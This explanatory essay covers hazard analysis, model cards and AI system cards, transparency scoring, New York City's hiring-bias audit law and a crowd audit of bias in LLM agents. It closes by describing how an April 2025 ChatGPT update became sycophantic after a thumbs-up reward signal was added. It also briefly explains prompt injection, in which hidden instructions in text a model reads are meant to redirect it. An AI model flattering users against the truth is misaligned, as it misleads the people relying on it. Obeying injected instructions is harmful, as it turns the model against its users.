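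Leveson developed the other method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and argues in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that engineers should concentrate on enforcing safe behaviour in the whole system instead of only preventing parts from failing. Analysts first define the hazard, which here is fuel touching metal hot enough to ignite it. They then map who or what controls each process and look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because the controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

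On the Nimrod, it is unsafe to send hot air through the duct when there may be fuel in the bay, or to keep pumping fuel after the tank is full. Shutting off the hot air would remove the danger, but the crew would have to know that fuel was there. Asking how they would know should have led analysts to discover that the bay had no detectors. STPA suits this accident because its questions apply even when every part works.

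Both examples benefit from hindsight. Either method could also have failed if the team had copied the false statement that the duct was in use only at engine start. At least one team member would therefore have needed to know the aircraft.

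## Model cards: which fields get filled in

The guide words in a HAZOP study prompt the team to consider deviations it might otherwise overlook. The model card began as a similar prompt for people who build machine-learning models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a page or two on what it is for and how well it works for different people. Until then, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers had compared models mainly by their overall scores on a test dataset.

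### The original template

The template has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that could change performance, and which of them the developer tested |
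| Metrics | The measures and decision thresholds, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise basic facts such as the mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and who bears them, safeguards, and especially fraught uses |
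| Caveats and recommendations | Further tests needed, and groups missing from the test data |

Mitchell and colleagues worried mainly about models that work worse for some groups than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed that such systems had higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Reporting results separately by sex and by race can miss a problem like this. In a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, the judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

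One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also lists race, skin type, camera and lighting as factors that might matter, and records that no public dataset of smiles had labels for them. A reader can therefore tell that the model wasn't tested by skin type, and why. On a card for the hypothetical medicines chatbot, language would be a factor, so the developer would have to report 1% for English and 12% for Polish instead of a pooled 2.1%.

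The template suits a model that takes one input and returns one output, such as a label for a photograph. It has no field for how a model behaves over a long conversation, what it does with tools such as web search, or how it interacts with other AI systems. It also has no field for flattery, which OpenAI was not testing for when it released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in 2025. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that their sections were not "intended to be complete or exhaustive" and that developers could adapt them. A similar warning had little effect on the estimates of students who were asked why cars fail to start.

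In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked separately which topics the template omits and which ones developers leave out. They drew mostly on AI ethics guidelines to list 43 topics that a model's documentation should cover, such as how the developer protects privacy or how a person can override the model. The template covers 20 of them. They then read five cards that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were trending on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table counts a topic if at least one of the five cards in each group mentioned it.

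| Cards | Topics in the template (20) | Topics not in the template (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Five praised cards | 11 | 2 |
| Five trending cards | 9 | 2 |

Topics in the template were five or six times as likely to appear in model cards as topics outside it. This is only weak evidence that the template directed developers' attention, because it includes things they like to report anyway, such as a model's architecture. The few topics that cards added to the template were mostly useful or flattering to the developer: instructions for using the model, its benefits to society, and efforts to reduce its computing costs. The cards also left out about half of what the template covers, so a longer template would solve only part of the problem.

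### What developers filled in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of model cards. It found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, or 43%, had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for words that indicated particular sections, including one on environmental impact, which is not among the original nine sections.

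| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the evaluation sections tended to give overall scores for the whole test set, so they often lacked the breakdown by group that was the original template's main purpose.

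Software wrote most of the environmental sections. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched the standard text of two model-building tools. The other 97 amount to 0.3% of all cards. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) describes a tool that fills in a model's performance figures and leaves intended use, limitations and ethical questions to the author. Tools like these can easily fill in a field when the answer is already recorded as a number, but they don't help with fields that require someone to think about what could go wrong.

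Studies from 2025 and 2026 found a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% of which included architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but few described them in depth. The sample is too small and the categories too different to measure progress since 2022.

Yang and colleagues report that engineering audits show the same pattern, with too much about performance and too little about risk, upkeep and accountability. They drew their 217 fields partly from the documentation of 240 popular AI projects, and they propose a score to help developers decide which fields to complete first. The score's starting weights come from how often existing projects complete each field, so a field that nearly all of them neglect could get a low priority. Firms make a similar mistake when they copy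 the most common fraud benchmarks into their audit checklists.

### System cards

The leading AI companies now publish model cards far longer than the page or two proposed in 2018. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares such cards.

Much of this material concerns dangerous capabilities and security. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered tests before and after release, including outside evaluations of whether the model could act autonomously. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 covered the risks of letting the model operate a computer, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. So these companies have added tool use, which the original template lacked. But not every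 "system card" has such content. Meta has used the name for 22 plain-language explanations of the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as those that rank posts.

Companies report less about social effects. Reuel and colleagues collected release reports from four large companies between July and October 2025 and graded their detail on a scale from 0 to 3. These are the average scores.

| Company | Sensitive content | Bias | Environment | Privacy | Labour |
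|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

All four gave more detail on sensitive content, such as hate speech, than on privacy or labour. One interviewee said companies concentrate on toxic output because it is already "in the corporate risk management model". Another said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The scores measure how fully a company described its tests, so a badly designed test could still score 3. Reuel and colleagues also left out evaluations that companies ran with bodies such as METR, a non-profit evaluator, because those covered other dangers, such as biological weapons. There is no matching set of scores for dangerous capabilities.

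Companies have also added new questions. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing consultancy, counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The later card includes a psychologist's analysis and the model's responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt.

Some of the new questions concern model welfare, meaning whether an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included a welfare assessment in which researchers let two copies of the model exchange messages with few instructions. The exchanges usually turned to consciousness and then to effusive thanks and spiritual language, which Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to produce. A test of single answers would have missed this pattern, because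 it developed over long exchanges between two AI systems. The pattern is not evidence that the model feels anything.

### What a blank can mean

A field may be empty because nobody ran the test, because the developer ran it and kept the result private, or because the question does not apply. The smile detector's results for skin type were missing because nobody had run the test, and the card included that explanation, but most cards include no reason for an empty field.

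Companies can leave many fields blank even when they have information to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers scored AI companies on 100 possible disclosures in 2023, using only what the companies had already published. The average score was 37. In 2024, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. The set of companies had changed, but new disclosures explained much of the rise. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

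Several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, so the fields they had earlier left blank on the subject did not apply to them. Others revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their models, which they had presumably already known and kept private.

The reason a field is blank can matter a great deal to a buyer. Suppose a hospital compares 100 chatbots, and none of their cards gives a failure rate in Polish.

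| Reason for the blank | Chatbots | Number that are dangerous in Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested it | 60 | 6 |
| The developer withheld a bad result | 15 | 15 |
| The chatbot does not offer Polish | 25 | 0 |

If the hospital picks one of these models at random, the chance that it is dangerous in Polish is 21%. If the cards gave the reason for each blank, the hospital would know whether the chance was 10%, 100% or zero. A form could provide a box for each of the three reasons. A developer with a bad result would be tempted to tick "not tested", but that would be a false statement, which is harder to defend than a blank. The original template has one instruction of this kind, which is that developers who cannot determine a model's risks should note that these risks "were considered but remain unknown".

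EvalEval, a research coalition, runs a website that shows undisclosed fields alongside disclosed ones. It never estimates a missing score, on the principle that "Gaps are data". Readers can see how much is missing but not why.

A completed field can be hard to interpret too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. One of its examples is a 99.4% score for GPT-5 on "MATH", a set of mathematics problems. The score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the test. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

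### Cost, law and reputation

Cost and caution probably explain more blank fields than the template does. In 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The wording of the indicators cannot explain that difference, because it was the same for every company.

Who a company sells to may partly explain how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on indicators about data, computing and other inputs, perhaps because business customers insist on knowing such things. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

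The average fell from 58 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had revised the indicators, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although the index still covered all three.

Companies also have legal reasons to say little about training data. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Reuel and colleagues think fear of revealing possibly unlawful uses of data has discouraged developers from adopting some kinds of documentation.

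The time it takes to write a card is a weaker excuse. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. But that time covers only the writing. Testing a medical chatbot in every language it offers would take far longer, and a developer at a non-profit told Reuel and colleagues that the organization lacked the research staff for social-impact evaluations.

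These pressures better explain why fields are left blank than why fields are missing from the template. Mitchell and colleagues had no product to protect by leaving out long conversations, which few models in 2018 could hold. Asking companies directly also seems to have some effect, because they disclosed more in the 2024 index, which used the same list as before. However, they knew that the researchers would publish a ranking, which gave them an incentive to disclose more.

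### Living documents and past incidents

A card that a developer writes at release cannot include what people discover later. Mitchell and colleagues showed why this matters with their second sample card, for a model that detects abusive comments. Some users had noticed that the model's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version treated groups more equally.

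Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a card that developers keep up to date. Safety hazards would get public identifiers, as software security flaws already do, so that users could check what the developer had fixed. A pharmacist's report of the missing warnings in Polish could lead to an entry even if nobody had thought of the problem before release. But an empty list of hazards would be as ambiguous as any other blank, since it could mean that the system is safe or that nobody has reported anything.

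In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues point out that developers have seldom adopted forms they must complete by hand. Their system collects published information automatically, and they deliberately left out most decisions that are unlikely to appear in published documents. The system can therefore reduce paperwork, but it cannot include results that a company never published.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that compares a new AI product with 2,034 past incidents and shows the user the most relevant ones. At first it compared them on eight features, such as the technology, the type of user and the setting. After 21 people familiar with AI tried it, the researchers used their comments to add 13 more features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and applicable laws. A language model acting as judge preferred the system's choices to those of a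 simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons before the change and 91.4% after it. The researchers had also revised the criteria for the second test in response to the same comments, so the improvement may partly reflect the new criteria. Neither test measured whether the system helped anyone prevent harm.

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches published literature for evidence that a given risk applies to a given use, and records the result on a "risk card". The researchers tested it on 200 real incidents and 120 invented cases in which the risk did not apply. When the system assessed the claim that something "is a risk", it missed 4 of the 200 real risks and raised 33 false alarms. When the researchers reworded the claim as "is not a risk", it missed 23 and raised 11 false alarms. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to wording, and on the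 reworded claims it did raise far fewer false alarms than the language model they compared it with (11 against 55). But the rewording also increased the number of missed risks from 4 to 23, which is a large difference for a safety reviewer.

Like a blank field, the risk card can be ambiguous, because the system gives the same verdict whether it finds evidence against a risk or too little evidence to decide. In one case, it rejected the risk that a model would predict house prices badly because it found studies of accurate models. The example was based on Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate.

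Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that the most important risk to flag may be one that has never occurred and that nobody has written about. British officials had the same difficulty when they judged the likelihood of future pandemics from past ones.

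## New York's hiring law: a bias audit with one measure

Developers can usually leave a field on a model card blank without breaking any law, but New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish how applicants of different sexes and races fare. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audit has one main measure, and employers largely decide for themselves whether they need one.

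### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses AI, statistics or other data analysis to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rules that define this phrase. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

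Suppose two companies use the same program to score applicants. The first gives the score 34% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a written test 33% each. The second gives the interview 34%, and the score and the test 33% each. If neither uses the score to overrule its staff, only the first needs an audit. An applicant could not learn the weights from a job advertisement, and recruiters may not follow them exactly.

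To use a covered tool, an employer must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCWP's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* says that auditors cannot have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the law does not require them to have any expertise.

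Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law sets no minimum result. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between men and women can publish the result and keep using the tool, although the employer may be breaking other anti-discrimination laws, which other agencies enforce.

### The impact ratio

For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of the group's applicants that the tool moves forward. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor uses the share who score above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

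If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The women's ratio just meets that threshold, but selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.78. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

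The impact ratio is an especially rough measure for small groups. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of sex, and 50 men and 50 women apply. Roughly one time in four, chance alone will make one sex's selection rate less than 0.8 times the other's. With 5,000 of each, this would practically never happen. The audits cover 14 combined groups, from seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes, so even a fair tool may well produce a low ratio for at least one group.

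### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of a particular tool and job. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the ratios they examined were above 0.8, which sounds far more reassuring. The samples differ, but both figures could be true of the same audits, so a vendor and a critic could each quote the one that suits them. For example, if an audit contains 20 ratios and each independently has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 56%.

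The low ratios appeared only when auditors separated applicants by race, or by race and sex together, not when they compared men with women overall. In 41% of these sets of results, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the others showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, since groups defined by both race and sex are smaller, but a ratio alone does not show which ones.

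About three-quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In one case the test "scores" came from a random-number generator, and another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither data set could have revealed much about how the tool treats real applicants.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

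Many applicants do not state their sex or race. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they could classify. The law requires auditors to publish the number of people they left out, but not to work out how including them could change the result.

Suppose that 50 more people of unknown sex apply in the earlier example. If all of them are women and the tool selects none, the women's rate is 40 / 150, or 27%. If it selects all 50, the rate is 90 / 150, or 60%. The men's rate is still 50%, so the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. (At the top of that range women would have the highest rate, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's 0.83.)

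In general, if the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* other applicants might belong to the group, its selection rate is between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). The ratio's range depends on who the missing applicants might be.

| The 50 missing applicants | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Half women, with the men's rate fixed at 50% | 0.64 | 1.04 |
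| Any mix of women and men | 0.52 | 1.30 |

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low the impact ratios in the published audits could be if the tools had selected none of a group's applicants whose sex or race was unknown. When they assumed, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate, because both rest on the worst case, that no unknown applicants in the group were selected. The researchers agree that the first assumption is unlikely, and the second may be wrong too, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

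They recommend that auditors publish such ranges and also calculate the selection rate for the unclassified applicants. Calculating that rate may help less than it seems. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 and all 50 were women, the women's ratio would be exactly 0.8. But if the 50 could be any mix of women and men, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.30. Only better information about who applied would narrow that range much.

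### What the template leaves out

The template covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Wright and colleagues mention that the first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that system could have shown ratios close to 1 for every group in the template.

For tools that give scores, the measure may also not reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men and 5 are women, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps at every possible cut-off, especially the ones employers use.

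Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If nine companies each select 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and a tenth selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95. All ten can publish that figure, although the tenth company's own ratio is 0.5. An employer may also rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Readers of a published audit often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted it.

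A company may also use several tools in succession, each with its own audit. If women have a ratio of 0.85 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but their ratio for the whole process is 0.85³, or 0.61.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample. This rule often removed the results for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. The exclusion makes sense with 500 applicants, because a rate based on nine people is very unreliable. But in a pooled sample of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is more than enough for a reliable rate. A minimum number of applicants would work better than a minimum percentage.

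The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the score predicts job performance. A program that chose applicants at random would usually get good impact ratios in a large sample, but it would be useless for hiring. Other laws cover this. According to Schwartz and Perry's *Key New York Employment Law Changes Workers Need*, once a worker shows that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, New York State law requires the employer to prove that the policy is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. But employers normally have to prove this only after someone complains, and a rejected applicant may not know they have a reason to complain.

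### Null compliance

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. Wright and colleagues report that the students found audits posted by 18 employers and notices about hiring software posted by 13. Any number of the 373 employers for which they found no audit, from none to all, could have been breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or unwilling to publish what the auditor had found. A few may have posted an audit somewhere the students didn't look.

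Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders cannot treat a missing audit as a violation because they don't know whether the law applies. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the law "essentially" leaves companies to determine whether it covers them. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the definition can skip the whole audit, whereas a developer who leaves one field blank skips only that question.

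Employers have a reason to reach that conclusion. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Defending a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with a ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring one. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may partly explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. Suppose 60 of 100 tools have good ratios and 40 have bad ones, and employers publish 20% of the good audits and 5% of the bad ones. The public sees 12 good audits and two bad ones, so 14% of published audits are bad, compared with 40% of all tools.

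Nobody has shown that employers behave this way, and some may simply have found the definition confusing. But the case supports the view that incentives shape what organisations look for. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments the city received before the law took effect. That research found that industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool and helped to keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits. If so, companies' interests shaped what auditors were required to examine.

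The wording still matters, because a narrow definition lets employers legally avoid the law. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, uses a broader definition that covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). A score with 33% of the weight in a hiring decision would probably qualify even if an interview had 34%, but employers will still have to judge what counts as substantial.

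### One problem or at least 17

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law over two years. City staff had checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. DLA Piper reports that city staff had not used their agency's "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which was available to help with technical questions. Both accounts describe the steps city staff skipped, but not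 the points they checked. The city may have asked fewer questions, or asked similar ones and accepted weaker answers. Cunningham and Witt think the difference suggests gaps in the city's criteria.

This is one of the better natural comparisons of oversight questions, because both groups reviewed the same companies and neither had a hiring tool to sell. It wasn't a controlled experiment, though, because the state auditors were looking for weaknesses in the city's work, while the city's staff had few resources and might have had to act on any violation they found. The 17 violations are also only potential ones, and DCWP declined to investigate them fully. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so they have an interest in how strictly the city reviews audits. The gap between one and 17 is so large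 that better reviewing probably explains some of it, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

The sample came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it can't show how common violations are among employers that published nothing. For those employers, the city relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP at the time told the City Council that the agency had received few complaints. The state auditors then called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

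The shortage of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Even with a perfect helpline, applicants who never received a notice would not know that a program had assessed them. DCWP nevertheless told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when investigating. A demonstration could help show how much weight an employer gives a score, which published audits don't include. But DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about.

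The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since appointed Sam Levine, a former director of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a Research and Analytics Division. Levine has concentrated on prices, subscriptions, workers' rights and decisions made by algorithms, and the law firm advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. His AI strategy, set out in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The agency's refusal to look for violators predates Levine, so the agency could still reverse it.

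### The case for a narrow measure

City officials had reasons to prefer a simple measure. Mayuga testified that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Staff without technical training can check whether 0.4 divided by 0.5 is 0.8, but would struggle to judge whether a test predicts who will be a good nurse. An auditor can calculate selection rates without seeing a vendor's code. A fixed formula also gives employers less to argue about than an instruction to "assess fairness", and should allow comparisons between tools and over time.

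Even with one measure, half of the audits contained a ratio low enough to deserve a closer look, and Gerchick and colleagues could count them only because the audits used a common formula. A broader review might have produced less information if employers could not afford it or the city could not check it. Other laws already prohibit discrimination by age or disability, so Local Law 144 did not have to cover every kind.

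The measure has been less comparable across audits than it should be. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did, because some auditors chose a different comparison group. Some audits used recent data and others used old data, and 86% omitted the date the employer started using the tool. The six researchers who collected the audits could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The audits took little work partly because other people did the rest. The city kept no central collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and copying out the figures.

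Enforcing the law was also hard. City staff had a simple measure and a workbook, but they found only one problem where state auditors found 17. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the city can enforce only the duty to audit and publish. Like the reviewers of the shuttle's paperwork, an agency that confirms an audit exists and is on the right web page is checking procedures, not whether anyone was treated unfairly.

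A simple measure can also give false reassurance. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group or indicate whether any applicants were missing. Another auditor passed tools when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed.

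These are stronger reasons to repair the measure than to abandon it. Requiring audits to report ranges for missing applicants and the employer's cut-off would add little cost, because the auditor already has the numbers needed to calculate the ranges and the employer knows its cut-off. A public register would make audits easier to find, and it would be more useful if employers had to list every tool that scores applicants, including tools they believe the law doesn't cover. Disability is harder to measure because many people don't disclose it, and conditions differ so much that a single selection rate would hide most of what matters. A reviewer would need to examine the test itself, for example by checking whether someone who uses a screen reader can complete it.

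Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a substitute for protected characteristics. This covers more kinds of harm than New York City's audit but does not specify a calculation. Connecticut will require notices instead of audits, although courts there may consider an employer's own tests for bias when someone sues. An employer in either state could avoid having to explain an unwelcome ratio by not testing, but it would then have less evidence to defend itself.

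### Bias outside hiring

Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion, but people now use AI agents for many other decisions. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in everyday activities, such as shopping and childcare, taken from a national survey of how Americans spend their time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote situations with two reasonable choices, then played 20 characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers checked whether the characters' choices differed by group.

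They found 506 cases, in all 17 areas of life that the survey covers. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the other characters did. In another, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. Across 20 situations, Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. If a personal assistant made the same assumption about a real user, it might phone a clinic instead of booking online, which would leave the user with fewer records to support a later complaint.

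The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is. The model was given each character's identity, which a real assistant might have to infer. The researchers were also looking for bias, and could rewrite a situation up to three times if no significant difference appeared. If the model had no bias, four attempts at the usual 5% threshold would give a 19% chance of a false alarm, or about 150 false alarms in the 804 combinations they tested. Most of the cases are still probably real, because when the researchers ran 306 of them on two other models, the groups' choices generally came out in the same order more than 90% of the time.

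The researchers then asked 500 American adults to compare these 306 cases in pairs and choose which needed review more urgently. Across 8,010 choices, the area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. The size of the gap between groups affected priority for political ideology, but hardly at all for race or gender identity. People gave higher priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where every member of a group chose the same thing. Local Law 144 directs auditors to one area of life and one measure of the gap, but neither the area nor the size of the gap was a good guide to which cases participants wanted reviewed.

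The crowd's priorities may still be wrong. Individuals barely agreed, choosing the same case 52.9% of the time when they saw the same pair. Some also overlooked bias that matched their own beliefs. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, but another thought it was realistic. A third rejected a result in which men called caregivers more often than women did, because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure."

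Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, even though the non-binary characters often behaved identically. An agency that used such a vote to decide what to audit could miss harms to small or unfamiliar groups, as an auditor does when leaving out groups below 2%. Alexander and colleagues recommend recording dissenting opinions alongside the rankings and recruiting people from the groups concerned. Their participants could choose only between cases the researchers had already found, so a crowd audit would also need a way for people to report new ones.

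## OpenAI's sycophantic model: testing that did not ask about flattery

A New York bias audit has one main measure, whereas OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release, according to Nathan Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). But when OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, no release test measured sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. The update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

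### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company builds and reviews updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI had put the model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into a single model and then evaluate it.

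OpenAI trains the model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each counts.

In April, OpenAI changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

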